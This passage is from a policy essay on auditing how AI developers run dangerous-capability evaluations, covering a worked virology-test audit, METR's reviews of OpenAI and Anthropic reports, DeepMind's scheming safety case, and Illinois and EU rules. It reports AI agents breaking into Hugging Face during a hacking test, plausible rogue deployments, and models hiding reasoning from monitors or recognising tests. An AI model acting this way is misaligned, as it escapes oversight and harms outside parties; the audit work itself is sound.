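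| How hard did staff try to bring out the capability? | Days spent, tools supplied, prompts tried, and scores along the way | Complete for days, tools and scores; prompts on site |
| How many times did staff run the test? | Run log | Complete |
| Did the tools work, and did the model cooperate? | Transcripts | Random sample plus any suspicious cases, on site |
| How did graders mark the answers? | Scoring rules, individual marks, and disagreements between graders | Complete rules, sample of marks |
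| What did staff leave out of the result? | List of exclusions, with the reason, the time and who decided | Complete |
| Did anybody change the criteria? | Every dated version of the criteria | Complete |
| Did anybody in the company disagree? | Written objections and the replies to them | Complete, with names redacted |
| How did the developer get from the result to the verdict? | Decision memo | Complete on evidence and reasoning, with commercial matters redacted |

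Records of how many times something happened have to be complete, because one missing entry can change the conclusion. There are enough transcripts and marks for auditors to check only a sample.

A redaction should hide what an entry contains without hiding that the entry exists. For instance, the developer can black out the text of a prompt, but not the line showing that somebody tried it on 4 March and got 51 per cent. Otherwise a redacted log could look like a complete log of fewer runs. The auditor should also be able to pick some redactions at random and read the hidden text on site, to check that it is commercially sensitive or hazardous.

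Although the memo and the objections concern the verdict, an auditor of the method uses them to check that the developer interpreted the result as the plan said it would. STREAM also covers whether staff disagreed about the results and how long they had to interpret them before release. If the company released the model the day after testing finished, an auditor should doubt that anyone considered the evidence carefully.

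### The same audit with two sets of files

Suppose the developer of the virology test hires an auditor to confirm that staff ran the test as planned, and at first provides only its safety policy and the final report. In the policy, the developer commits to testing whether each new model can help with biological weapons, using a version with most refusals removed. The report describes 200 questions, ten days of prompting, a single run and a score of 46 per cent against a cutoff of 50.

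The auditor can check that the test in the report is the kind the policy promises, and can criticise its design. But the report is the developer's own account of what staff did, and the auditor has nothing in the file to compare it with, not even a test plan. The auditor therefore can't confirm that staff ran the test as planned, which is what the developer asked for. The auditor could sign a statement that the test, as the developer describes it, meets the policy, but the statement should add that nobody outside the company has checked the description.

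The developer then adds the dated test plan and the run log, and lets the auditor choose which transcripts to read. The log has 26 entries. The first 24 are short trials of different prompts on practice questions, spread over ten days, as the plan required. The other two are full runs, though the plan called for one. The plan is dated four days before the first full run, and both runs used the same version of the model.

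The log also shows that the staff opened the score of the first full run an hour before they discarded it. The auditor reads the transcripts of all thirty questions on which the search tool reportedly failed and confirms that it failed on every one. The staff therefore had a valid reason to repeat the run, though they might not have looked for one if the score had been low.

The auditor next samples answers from the second run. The model got 92 answers right and 108 wrong, and the wrong ones matter more here because a broken tool or a refusal would make the model seem safer than it is. Eight more correct answers would have raised the score to 50 per cent and turned the pass into a fail. If eight of the 108 wrong answers were due to such faults, an auditor who read a random 33 of the 108 would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. A sample of 33 from all 200 answers would give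 only about a 77 per cent chance. If the auditor finds even one fault, they then read all 108.

If the auditor finds no tool failures or refusals in the 33 randomly chosen wrong answers, the signed statement can report that. It can also confirm that the plan predates the full runs, and that staff used the planned model and spent the planned time on prompting. It must also report that staff made two full runs instead of one and discarded the first after seeing its score, with no written rule for doing so. The auditor therefore can't confirm without qualification that staff ran the test as planned, but readers learn where they departed from the plan. The statement still doesn't cover whether 46 per cent was the right score or whether the model gives beginners significant help.

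The auditor can test the assumption that the log includes every run by comparing the log with the count of requests kept by the computers that run the model, provided that the testing team can't edit that count. An unexplained block of 200 requests would suggest a missing run. The comparison would catch a forgotten run or a clumsy attempt to hide one, but not a run on a separate copy of the model that the auditor doesn't know about. To rule that out, the auditor would have to account for the company's computing power, a step that Brundage and colleagues expect only at the higher levels.

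Accountants and internal auditors distinguish limited assurance, which rests on fewer checks, from reasonable assurance, which requires enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely. Gomez and colleagues note that auditors need a minimum level of access to offer reasonable assurance. The first set of files falls well short of that minimum for judging whether staff followed the plan. The second probably meets it, as long as the auditor states the assumption about the log.

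### Trade secrets

Developers have good reasons not to hand over their files. Prompting methods and test software have commercial value, and Gomez and colleagues warn that a detailed description of a company's safeguards could help an attacker bypass them. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken AI research from at least two leading companies.

One solution is to let auditors see the material without taking it away. Gomez and colleagues describe a "clean room" in which auditors work on a computer cut off from outside networks, with copying and screen capture disabled, while the company logs everything they do. Generalist auditors would see only policies and governance records, and a few technical specialists would see the rest. Companies already use similar arrangements when they inspect each other's confidential data before a merger.

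In a clean room, the developer can watch the auditor work. A company that sees which transcripts the auditor opens will learn what to clean up before next year's audit. Brundage and colleagues want secure environments that also prevent the company from observing or influencing the auditors' tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both sides' secrets, but so far only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

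Secrecy is a weaker objection to a method audit than to a result audit. The auditor doesn't need the model's weights. The run log, the list of exclusions and the dated criteria contain few trade secrets. If a developer refuses to show even these, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do when a client withholds evidence without good reason. In the virology example, the auditor would report that the developer had not shown how many times it ran the test, and readers should give the pass less weight.

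### Hazardous content

Some transcripts may contain information that could help someone make a weapon. Under STREAM, developers leave hazardous details out of the public report and show them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, which then contributes a statement to the report. Reed and colleagues accepted such statements as meeting the relevant criteria.

Having the auditor read hazardous material in a secure room seems a good arrangement for a method audit, because only the questions, prompts and transcripts are likely to be hazardous. But for a virology evaluation, the auditor has to know enough virology to recognise when a faulty question caused a wrong answer, and few people have both that expertise and permission to see the material.

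Developers also worry that published test questions will end up in the training data of later models and spoil the test. This justifies keeping most of the questions private, but not withholding them from an auditor. Reed and colleagues point out that even one published example would give readers a much better idea of what a private test measures.

### Cost

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit at AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and one at AAL-2 at least $1 million. In an illustrative plan for internal auditors, Gomez and colleagues allow 100 days to examine one company's evaluation of hacking capabilities. Staufer and colleagues say that auditors are already short of time and that thorough reporting takes more of it, which could be hardest on small organisations.

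A method audit should cost less than a full audit at AAL-2, because it covers less of the company. Software can record model versions, run times and scores automatically. Staff would have to write down why they excluded a run or changed a criterion, but that takes a few minutes if they do it at the time.

Reading transcripts is the expensive part, especially when a model takes thousands of steps over a single task. Kirgis and colleagues recommend having AI models search the transcripts for specific problems and checking their findings against human judgements. They argue that a model can be a poor agent and still a competent reader, because spotting a particular behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out the task. This is their reply to the objection that somebody then has to evaluate the AI judge, and perhaps also whatever is used to evaluate it. They also think money is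 better spent on reading a few logs closely than on extra runs.

Their reply is persuasive for obvious faults, such as a tool that stops responding. For subtler problems, auditors have good reason to read the flagged transcripts themselves, because Treutlein and colleagues' automated agent lost evidence in its summaries.

The audit will cost most if the developer starts keeping records only after the auditor arrives. By then, staff may not remember why they discarded a run six months earlier, and they cannot show when they made a plan that they never wrote down.

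## Outside reviews of developers' evaluations so far

Since 2025, a few outside reviewers have seen some of the internal records needed to audit a developer's evaluation methods and have published their conclusions. The reviewers of OpenAI's gpt-oss models examined only the method. METR judged the reasoning and the verdict separately in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and repeatedly accepted a verdict while criticizing the reasoning behind it.

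### OpenAI's gpt-oss models

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that anyone can download and train further. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) explains that testing only the released version would miss what an attacker could add. Staff therefore trained the model as an attacker might, first to stop refusing dangerous requests and then to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. They did this to see whether it would reach "High" capability, a threshold in OpenAI's frontier AI framework.

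OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review this method. METR (2025) described its task as intentionally narrow. Its recommendations had to concern elicitation or additional tests, matter for catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

The reviewers saw an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data and transcripts of test runs, and they had an hour to question the researchers. The draft results and transcripts came from o4-mini, another OpenAI model on which staff had already tried the method. OpenAI then used the reviewers' advice when it ran its experiments on gpt-oss-120b. The reviewers reran nothing, so they reviewed almost nothing but the method. They also gave their advice before the retrained gpt-oss-120b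 had any scores, which helped because nobody could tailor the advice to those scores.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which the model has to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the experts in all of the four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so a fault in that test could have decided whether a model counted as High. METR wanted OpenAI to check the test further and to use training data that resembled it more closely. It also asked OpenAI to report how often the model refused, so that readers could distinguish refusals from inability to answer.

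OpenAI says that the three reviewers made 22 recommendations in total and that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked as urgent. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, so OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. It added training data in which o3 had planted errors in biology protocols. It also wrote a new test of 156 questions about unpublished procedures, in case models had seen the published ones in training. On both tests, every model scored below the expert level OpenAI used for comparison.

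OpenAI explained why it rejected three of the urgent recommendations. One was to drop ProtocolQA from the threshold decision, because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test because it measured something the others missed. Another recommendation was to give the model several attempts at every test and keep the best, but OpenAI thought this would add little.

The two accounts don't quite match. METR understood OpenAI to have adopted nine of its 17 recommendations, but METR's own table adds up to eight. OpenAI's total of 12 urgent items is also hard to explain. METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and marked only six as urgent. The other two reviewers made the remaining five, so the total should be at most 11. Perhaps OpenAI split or relabelled some. A published list of every recommendation, with the reply to each, would have settled the counts.

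METR and OpenAI also had a more important disagreement, about the criteria for deciding that a model has High capability. METR had asked for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it decides through a "holistic process" that takes into account test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share the thresholds, the reasons for them, or how it had preregistered them. OpenAI lists its clarification of the criteria among the recommendations it implemented, but METR counts the request as only partly met.

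The reviewers could therefore examine how OpenAI measured the model's abilities, but not how it turned the measurements into a pass. Their work supports the claim that OpenAI made a serious attempt to bring out dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group decided that gpt-oss-120b fell short of High. SecureBio provided evidence about a result through testing it did for OpenAI, separate from the methodology review. It found that a retrained gpt-oss-120b generally did better on biosecurity tasks than the open model DeepSeek R1-0528, which had no such retraining, but worse than o3.

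METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI asked for one substantial cut, a comparison between the published paper and the earlier draft, saying drafts are confidential. METR had used the comparison to discuss how OpenAI responded to the request for clear criteria. METR says its conclusions stayed the same, but readers lost some of the evidence on the point on which the two organisations disagreed most.

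### Anthropic's first sabotage report

Anthropic's sabotage risk reports assess whether a model might, on its own initiative, act against its developer or others in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by hiding a back door in code or undermining safety research. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. The report was published with an internal review and a review by METR.

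Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the argument and on the passages it planned to redact. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers received the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from Anthropic's tests for misalignment, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below a threshold for autonomy. They rated each major claim separately on whether Anthropic had supplied enough information, whether its reasoning was sound, and whether they agreed.

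METR agreed that the risk was very low but objected to one of the main arguments. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so staff would have noticed signs of bad motives. METR thought a model could learn in training not to write such reasoning down, and could learn to recognise a test without mentioning it. This made METR slightly less confident in the conclusion, but it still accepted it because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had given no cause for alarm.

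Anthropic had also cited the success of human teams and AI agents in its auditing game. METR wasn't surprised that they succeeded, because the planted behaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger. METR learned little from the result about whether Anthropic would catch something subtler.

The clearest benefit of the review came from a checklist of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm. One was that nobody had penalised the model during training for writing down misaligned thoughts. Such penalties can teach a model to keep those thoughts out of its written reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor. Anthropic first answered that there had been a negligible amount of training pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

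Nothing suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. It was mistaken about its own training process and found out because an outsider asked for more than a simple confirmation. METR's other checks were less thorough. It had permission to interview employees who hadn't seen the checklist answers, but it was able to interview only one, who didn't substantially contradict those answers. It couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into newer models.

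An earlier version of METR's review included 17 minor and 6 significant objections. The published version had 9 minor and 3 significant objections, some of them new. Anthropic had the right to review the text before publication and changed nothing, but METR couldn't publish the answers to the checklist.

### A survey of sixteen employees

METR's later reviews, of reports on Claude Opus 4.6, were more critical. In February 2026, Anthropic again asked for an external review of its sabotage report, showed METR the five passages it had removed from the public version, and answered more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". Its main objections to the case for that conclusion were that Anthropic had relied on artificial scenarios to look for misalignment, without studying in depth how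 often the model recognised them as tests, and that Anthropic had very little evidence of what the model couldn't do.

Most of that evidence came from a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. The company's standard tests of autonomy had become too easy for its models, so it asked staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought so.

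At first, five of them had answered differently, with three calling it likely and two saying it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It did not follow up in this way with the employees whose answers had been reassuring. The invented developer made a similar mistake when it looked for faults in its virology test only after seeing a worrying score. The five may well have misread the question, but some of the other eleven could have too.

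METR found further problems with the survey's questions in a second review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covered Anthropic's February 2026 report. The lowest estimate that employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so somebody who thought the chance was 1 per cent would have ticked the same box as somebody who thought it was 49 per cent. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs to a decision about whether the model had reached a threshold, and the key question appeared in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see".

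METR learned of another mistake from Anthropic's replies to its questions. One of the five employees never directly answered the question when Anthropic followed up, but Anthropic counted that person among those who thought the model fell short. The correct result was that 15 employees put the chance below 50 per cent, some only after the follow-up, and one had not answered. A reader of the public report could not have found this error, though they could have criticised the size of the survey.

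Some of METR's criticisms were about how the verdict was drawn from the survey. Even if Opus 4.6 can't fully automate AI research, it might speed up that research enough to be dangerous, for instance by running every experiment while people choose the direction. Anthropic had also assumed that a model would automate AI research before other sciences, so it treated AI research as an early warning for them. METR thought this assumption was probably right but wanted an argument for it.

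METR (2026) concluded that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research.

Much of that evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model. A reviewer advising on the release of Opus 4.6 would have had the survey and whatever else Anthropic was willing to share, but no evidence from months of public use. METR says that without outside evidence it would have asked for much more information and might have classed some of its objections as critical. The verdict was probably right, but by METR's account Anthropic's report did not show that it was.

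Anthropic responded to both reviews. After it revised the sabotage report in March, METR dropped two significant and six minor objections, and one that Anthropic had already answered privately. Several of these were requests for Anthropic to explain its reasoning. METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey result too, so it published one review of the report as it stood and another that took the expected correction into account. The second still rated the evidence as inadequate.

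Anthropic's private replies to METR sometimes reduced one concern and raised another. Anthropic said that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated what Opus 4.6 could do. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. A reviewer interested only in the verdict would have missed the second concern.

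Anthropic could have vetoed the publication of either review but didn't. The only edit was to one minor objection to the sabotage report, which METR reworded to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR wants future agreements to give the developer control only over confidential details.

### How often METR accepted a claim but not the reasoning

METR rated reasoning and agreement separately, so its tables show how often the two ratings differed. The counts below use the first version of the Opus 4.6 sabotage review and the updated version of the review on automated research.

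| METR's review | Claims rated | Reasoning sufficient | Significant issues in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, Opus 4 (October 2025) | 16 | 13: agreed with all | 3: agreed with 1, mostly agreed with 2 |
| Sabotage, Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 15 | 7: agreed with all | 8: agreed with 2, mostly agreed with 5, uncertain about 1 |
| Automated research, Opus 4.6 (May 2026) | 5 | 2: agreed with all | 3: agreed with 2, uncertain about 1 |

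METR found significant issues in the reasoning for 14 of the 36 claims, but it still agreed or mostly agreed with 12 of those 14 and disagreed outright with none. The issues did affect its confidence. It agreed without reservation with only five of the 14, compared with all 22 claims whose reasoning it found sufficient.

These figures overstate how independent the ratings were. Several claims rest on the same evidence, so one weak test can lower several ratings at once. Some of the agreement also follows from how METR defined its scale. An issue counts as "significant" if it creates real uncertainty about a claim without affecting the report's main conclusion, and as "critical" if it makes METR disagree with that conclusion. METR therefore couldn't say how serious a flaw in the reasoning was until it had decided whether the conclusion was right.

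The survey would have been just as poor a way to rule out a dangerous ability if Opus 4.6 had turned out to have it, but METR would then presumably have called the survey's faults critical. An auditor who examines only methods needs a scale that doesn't depend on whether the model has the ability, such as how likely the procedure would be to miss a dangerous model.

### Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming

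A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one to show that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was unable to cause severe harm through scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer doesn't share. Google DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled people and have at least a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. According to its tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't meet these requirements.

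*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) describes a review that six outsiders carried out on their own initiative. Each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They used public documents, and Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. They examined the method and whether it supported the verdict, but did not test the model or decide for themselves whether it was safe.

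Barrett and colleagues looked for reasons to doubt each step of the argument. Google DeepMind had claimed that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm, and inferred that an AI system under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers found that this claim rested on a short analogy with human employees, and they offered two counter-examples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

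The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike failures were both accidents, so they show that one bad change can get past ordinary checks, but not how much stealth a deliberate saboteur would need. Google DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm" in its safety case, so the reviewers chose their own definition, which included losses of more than $1 billion. Knight Capital lost less than half that amount, but CrowdStrike's failure met the definition, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the United Kingdom alone.

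The reviewers also rated how strongly Google DeepMind's test results supported different claims. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked exceptional stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. One reason for the weak rating was that Google DeepMind hadn't shown that the model performed as well as it could in the tests.

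Another of their criticisms supports method audits more directly. They argued that tests of a model can't justify releasing a system that could cause severe harm unless somebody also checks the developer's processes and organisation. Safety engineers in aviation and nuclear power already work this way. The reviewers couldn't make these checks on Google DeepMind from published papers, or even tell whether the company had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had written it purely as research.

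The exercise ended after one round of comments, without a revised safety case. The reviewers say that with closer contact they might have rejected the argument early and asked for the missing information before doing any more work. They had little confidential material to protect, so they were freer to publish than METR had been, but they had far fewer chances to correct misunderstandings. METR withdrew objections several times after Anthropic explained something that wasn't in its report, and similar explanations might have resolved some of the doubts about Google DeepMind's safety case.

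### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In February 2026, METR began a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It made its own assessment of whether AI agents used inside the companies might cause harm on purpose, rather than reviewing a developer's evaluation. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how fast they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them.

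METR concluded that the agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes as a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge. This conclusion is about the state of several companies, and nobody could have reached it by checking whether one company's staff had followed a protocol. It depended on facts about internal monitoring as well as tests of the models.

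METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then decide which of their non-public evidence METR could disclose, but they had no editorial control over the public report, according to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's repost of METR's summary. This was a clear improvement on a general veto. But outsiders can't see what METR told each company in the private reports or check what the company did about it.

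### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. METR investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, and published its findings on 26 August, according to METR's *Featured Research*.

A test of this kind measures how well a model can hack. The developer could have scored every task and judged the model's ability correctly while the test was harming an outside company. A method auditor should therefore check whether the testers can keep a model inside the test environment, whether they would notice if it got out, and how quickly they could stop it. The records that reveal selective reporting or poor elicitation may not contain this information.

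OpenAI originally gave METR two days at its offices. After the data turned out to have limitations, OpenAI invited METR back twice to look at more data and run further experiments. The extra visits presumably made the findings more reliable, but METR had no right to them and depended on OpenAI's agreement. Critics objected that METR had analysed the transcripts with AI, including a model responsible for some of the misbehaviour. That would be a serious weakness if models were covering for each other.

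### Reviews that developers chose to allow

The gpt-oss review is good evidence that outsiders can improve a test method within a few weeks without judging the result. METR's reviews of Anthropic show that a reviewer can accept a conclusion and still find the evidence for it inadequate. There are few cases, and all involve willing developers, but this matters little here because one example is enough to show that something is possible.

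Which evaluations get reviewed matters a great deal for estimating how often developers' verdicts are wrong. METR accepted the main conclusion of all three Anthropic reports, but the reports came from one company in less than a year, and two covered the same model. The developers also chose to take part. A company that expected an embarrassing review could have declined, and the missing review could not have been counted.

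Anthropic's veto raises a problem like that of unreported test runs. If a developer can suppress unfavourable reviews, the published ones will look favourable whatever reviewers usually find. There is no sign that Anthropic has used its veto this way. It let METR say publicly that the Opus 4.6 reviews were under way, so people would have noticed if one had failed to appear. It also let METR publish its statement that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. But a less confident developer might use the same veto to suppress unfavourable reviews.

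METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, so it avoids one of the pressures that Gujarat's pollution auditors faced. But it relies on the companies for free use of their models and for cooperation with its next review. This dependence could make a reviewer more lenient without anyone intending it, and readers can't tell from the published reviews whether it has.

The developer's choice of what to have reviewed also limits what reviewers can find. METR did not review the two sections on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's February 2026 report. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against requests for help with biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor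 chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). This was a failure of safeguards rather than of testing, and METR might not have found it even if it had reviewed those sections. Still, a reader who knew only that outsiders had reviewed the February report could easily have assumed they had reviewed all of it.

Reviews can also go out of date quickly. METR's May 2026 review applied only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and Anthropic had announced the stronger Claude Mythos Preview a month earlier. By August, Anthropic had raised its own estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blogger's commentary (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the August report but had not done so when the report came out.

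The reviews barely cover one part of a method audit, which is confirming that the developer reported every run. METR describes the materials it received for the gpt-oss review and its three reviews of Anthropic's reports, and doesn't mention a complete run log. It could judge the design of a test, read some transcripts and question the staff, but it could not do the check that changed the auditor's statement in the virology example.

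## What laws and voluntary commitments tell auditors to check

METR and the other outside reviewers worked mostly by invitation and saw what developers chose to show them. An Illinois law will require yearly audits of the largest developers from 2028, and six companies promised at the White House in September 2026 to bring in outside auditors. How much an auditor has to examine depends on the wording of the law or commitment. A law can require auditors to check whether staff followed the company's rules without requiring them to judge whether the rules were good or whether a particular model should have passed.

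### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From January 2028, these developers must each publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it reviews that assessment before releasing the model. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, through a model doing something such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

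Section 10(d) of the Act requires the company to hire a third party every year to audit its "compliance with the requirements of this Section". Section 10 contains the framework duty and several others. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and recommends better ways to ensure compliance. The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given senior staff the responsibility and power to carry them out.

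The Illinois General Assembly did not define "substantially complied" or "material". In the virology example, staff made two full runs when the plan called for one, and an auditor would have to decide whether that matters enough to report. Under the Act, auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but accountants wrote most of those standards for company accounts, and the standards don't cover how to handle a discarded test run.

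The second run may not break any rule the auditor is checking. The company has to comply with its published framework, which may be much less detailed than its test plans. If the framework promises only to test whether each model can help with biological weapons, staff could ignore their own plan and still keep that promise. The auditor might then raise the extra run as a weakness in internal controls.

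The Act does less to ensure that the tests are good. A framework has to describe how the company "approaches" each matter on a list, including the use of national and international standards, but the company chooses the approach. A developer could comply fully even if its framework called for testing a model that refuses half the questions. The audit is therefore closer to the compliance reviews that Homewood and colleagues describe than to a full method audit. A demanding auditor could still use the assessment of internal controls to criticise a test's design.

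### Whether the auditor can question a pass

If an auditor agrees that the developer followed its framework but suspects that the model should have failed, that suspicion is outside the audit on a narrow reading of the Act. Section 10 requires a company to have a way of assessing its models and to follow it, but no part of the framework duty requires the assessment to be correct. The auditor's report must include details such as the lead auditor's signature, but none of its required contents concern whether the company judged a model correctly.

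Some lawyers describe the audit in similarly narrow terms. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it an "annual compliance audit". Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, also write that the third party will audit developers' compliance. DLA Piper (2026) describes it more broadly, as an audit of AI models. These are law firms' summaries for clients and aren't legally binding.

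The broader reading starts from Section 10(f), which forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. An auditor of compliance with Section 10 has to consider this provision too. If a developer announces that its model gives beginners no significant help with a biological weapon, it is making a statement about catastrophic risk. The auditor can't tell whether that statement is false without asking whether the evaluation result behind it was right.

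The duty to comply with the framework may lead to the same question. Suppose the virology developer promises in its framework to add extra safeguards to any model that gives beginners significant help. If a model that reached this threshold passed by mistake and the developer sold it without the safeguards, the developer broke its promise. An auditor checking compliance would therefore have to decide whether the model had reached the threshold. If the developer instead promises safeguards whenever its safety team *determines* that a model gives significant help, selling the model after a mistaken pass doesn't break the promise. Companies write their own frameworks, and their lawyers will presumably prefer the second wording.

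Section 17 gives the broader reading some further support. It lets a developer follow a federal law instead of the Illinois one if the federal law is at least roughly as strict. One condition is that the federal law requires independent audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks", with requirements substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. This suggests that legislators thought their own audits covered the assessment too. But the phrase is weak evidence, because "assessment" can mean either the work of assessing a risk or the conclusion reached.

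There is an exception to 10(f) for statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose somebody finds a prompt six months after release that raises the virology score to 60 per cent. The developer's statement was probably false, but it would still be lawful if the developer honestly believed it and had reasonable grounds. A score of 46 per cent after ten days of prompting, along with an inconclusive trial of forty beginners, might be reasonable grounds. An auditor who applied 10(f) would therefore examine the evidence and reasoning the developer had at the time, much as accountants do when they audit an estimate.

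The exception gives selective reporting less protection. If the developer publishes the 46 per cent score and says staff ran the test once, the second claim is false. Staff also knew that in the discarded run the model had scored 54 per cent on the questions where the search tool worked. The developer would struggle to call that omission reasonable, even if the model deserved to pass.

On balance, the text seems to let an auditor challenge a pass that the evidence couldn't reasonably support, but it doesn't require the auditor to decide every pass or fail result again. No audit has tested this reading yet, because the duty doesn't begin until 2028.

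### What an Illinois auditor gets to see

The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the company publishes under the Act. How much this covers depends partly on whether the auditor must check only that staff followed the framework or must also consider whether a published pass was misleading. Even under the narrower duty, the auditor could insist on seeing the run log if the framework includes rules about testing. The broader duty gives the auditor a stronger claim to the transcripts, the individual marks and the memo that explains the verdict.

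Section 10(d) doesn't specify who settles a dispute about what is necessary. But the auditor's report must describe the information the auditor reviewed, so a refusal could become public. The company may also make auditors work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions are sensible for hazardous virology transcripts, but they would make it harder to compare a test plan with a log of several hundred entries, and a company could use them to slow down an unwelcome audit.

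Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company has to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The company doesn't need the auditor's approval to release a model, and audits happen once a year, so a model could be on sale for months before an auditor examines how the company tested it.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one if a company skips the audit, fails to follow its own framework or makes a misleading statement. A wrong verdict carries no separate penalty. Even for a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, so large developers may worry more about the embarrassment of a bad report than about the fine.

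The Act addresses some of the conflicts of interest that weakened pollution audits in Gujarat. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor.

### Other American states

Illinois appears to be the only state to require an audit every year. Capitol News Illinois reports that New York's law called for a single independent audit when a developer became large enough to qualify. Latham & Watkins found no equivalent requirement in New York or California.

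California's SB 813 and AB 1405 (2026) deal more with who does the checking. SB 813 covers independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 covers auditors who register with the state. Later standards would determine much of what these organisations and auditors have to examine. A register can exclude some unsuitable auditors, but it doesn't specify whether a suitable one should read the virology protocol, check the log or mark the answers again.

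### The European Union's tests and evaluators

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives more detail on what makes a good evaluation. Developers can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In its Safety and Security chapter, signatories promise that their evaluations will have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. In the virology test, a broken search tool would threaten internal validity, because the score would partly measure the tool. External validity depends on whether questions about harmless viruses predict help with a real weapon. The test is reproducible if repeating it under the same conditions gives a consistent result.

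Signatories also promise to elicit a model's capabilities as fully as a realistic wrongdoer could. These promises give a method auditor standards for judging a protocol, which the Illinois Act largely lacks. A developer could follow its own plan exactly and still fall short of the Code because the plan allowed too little prompting.

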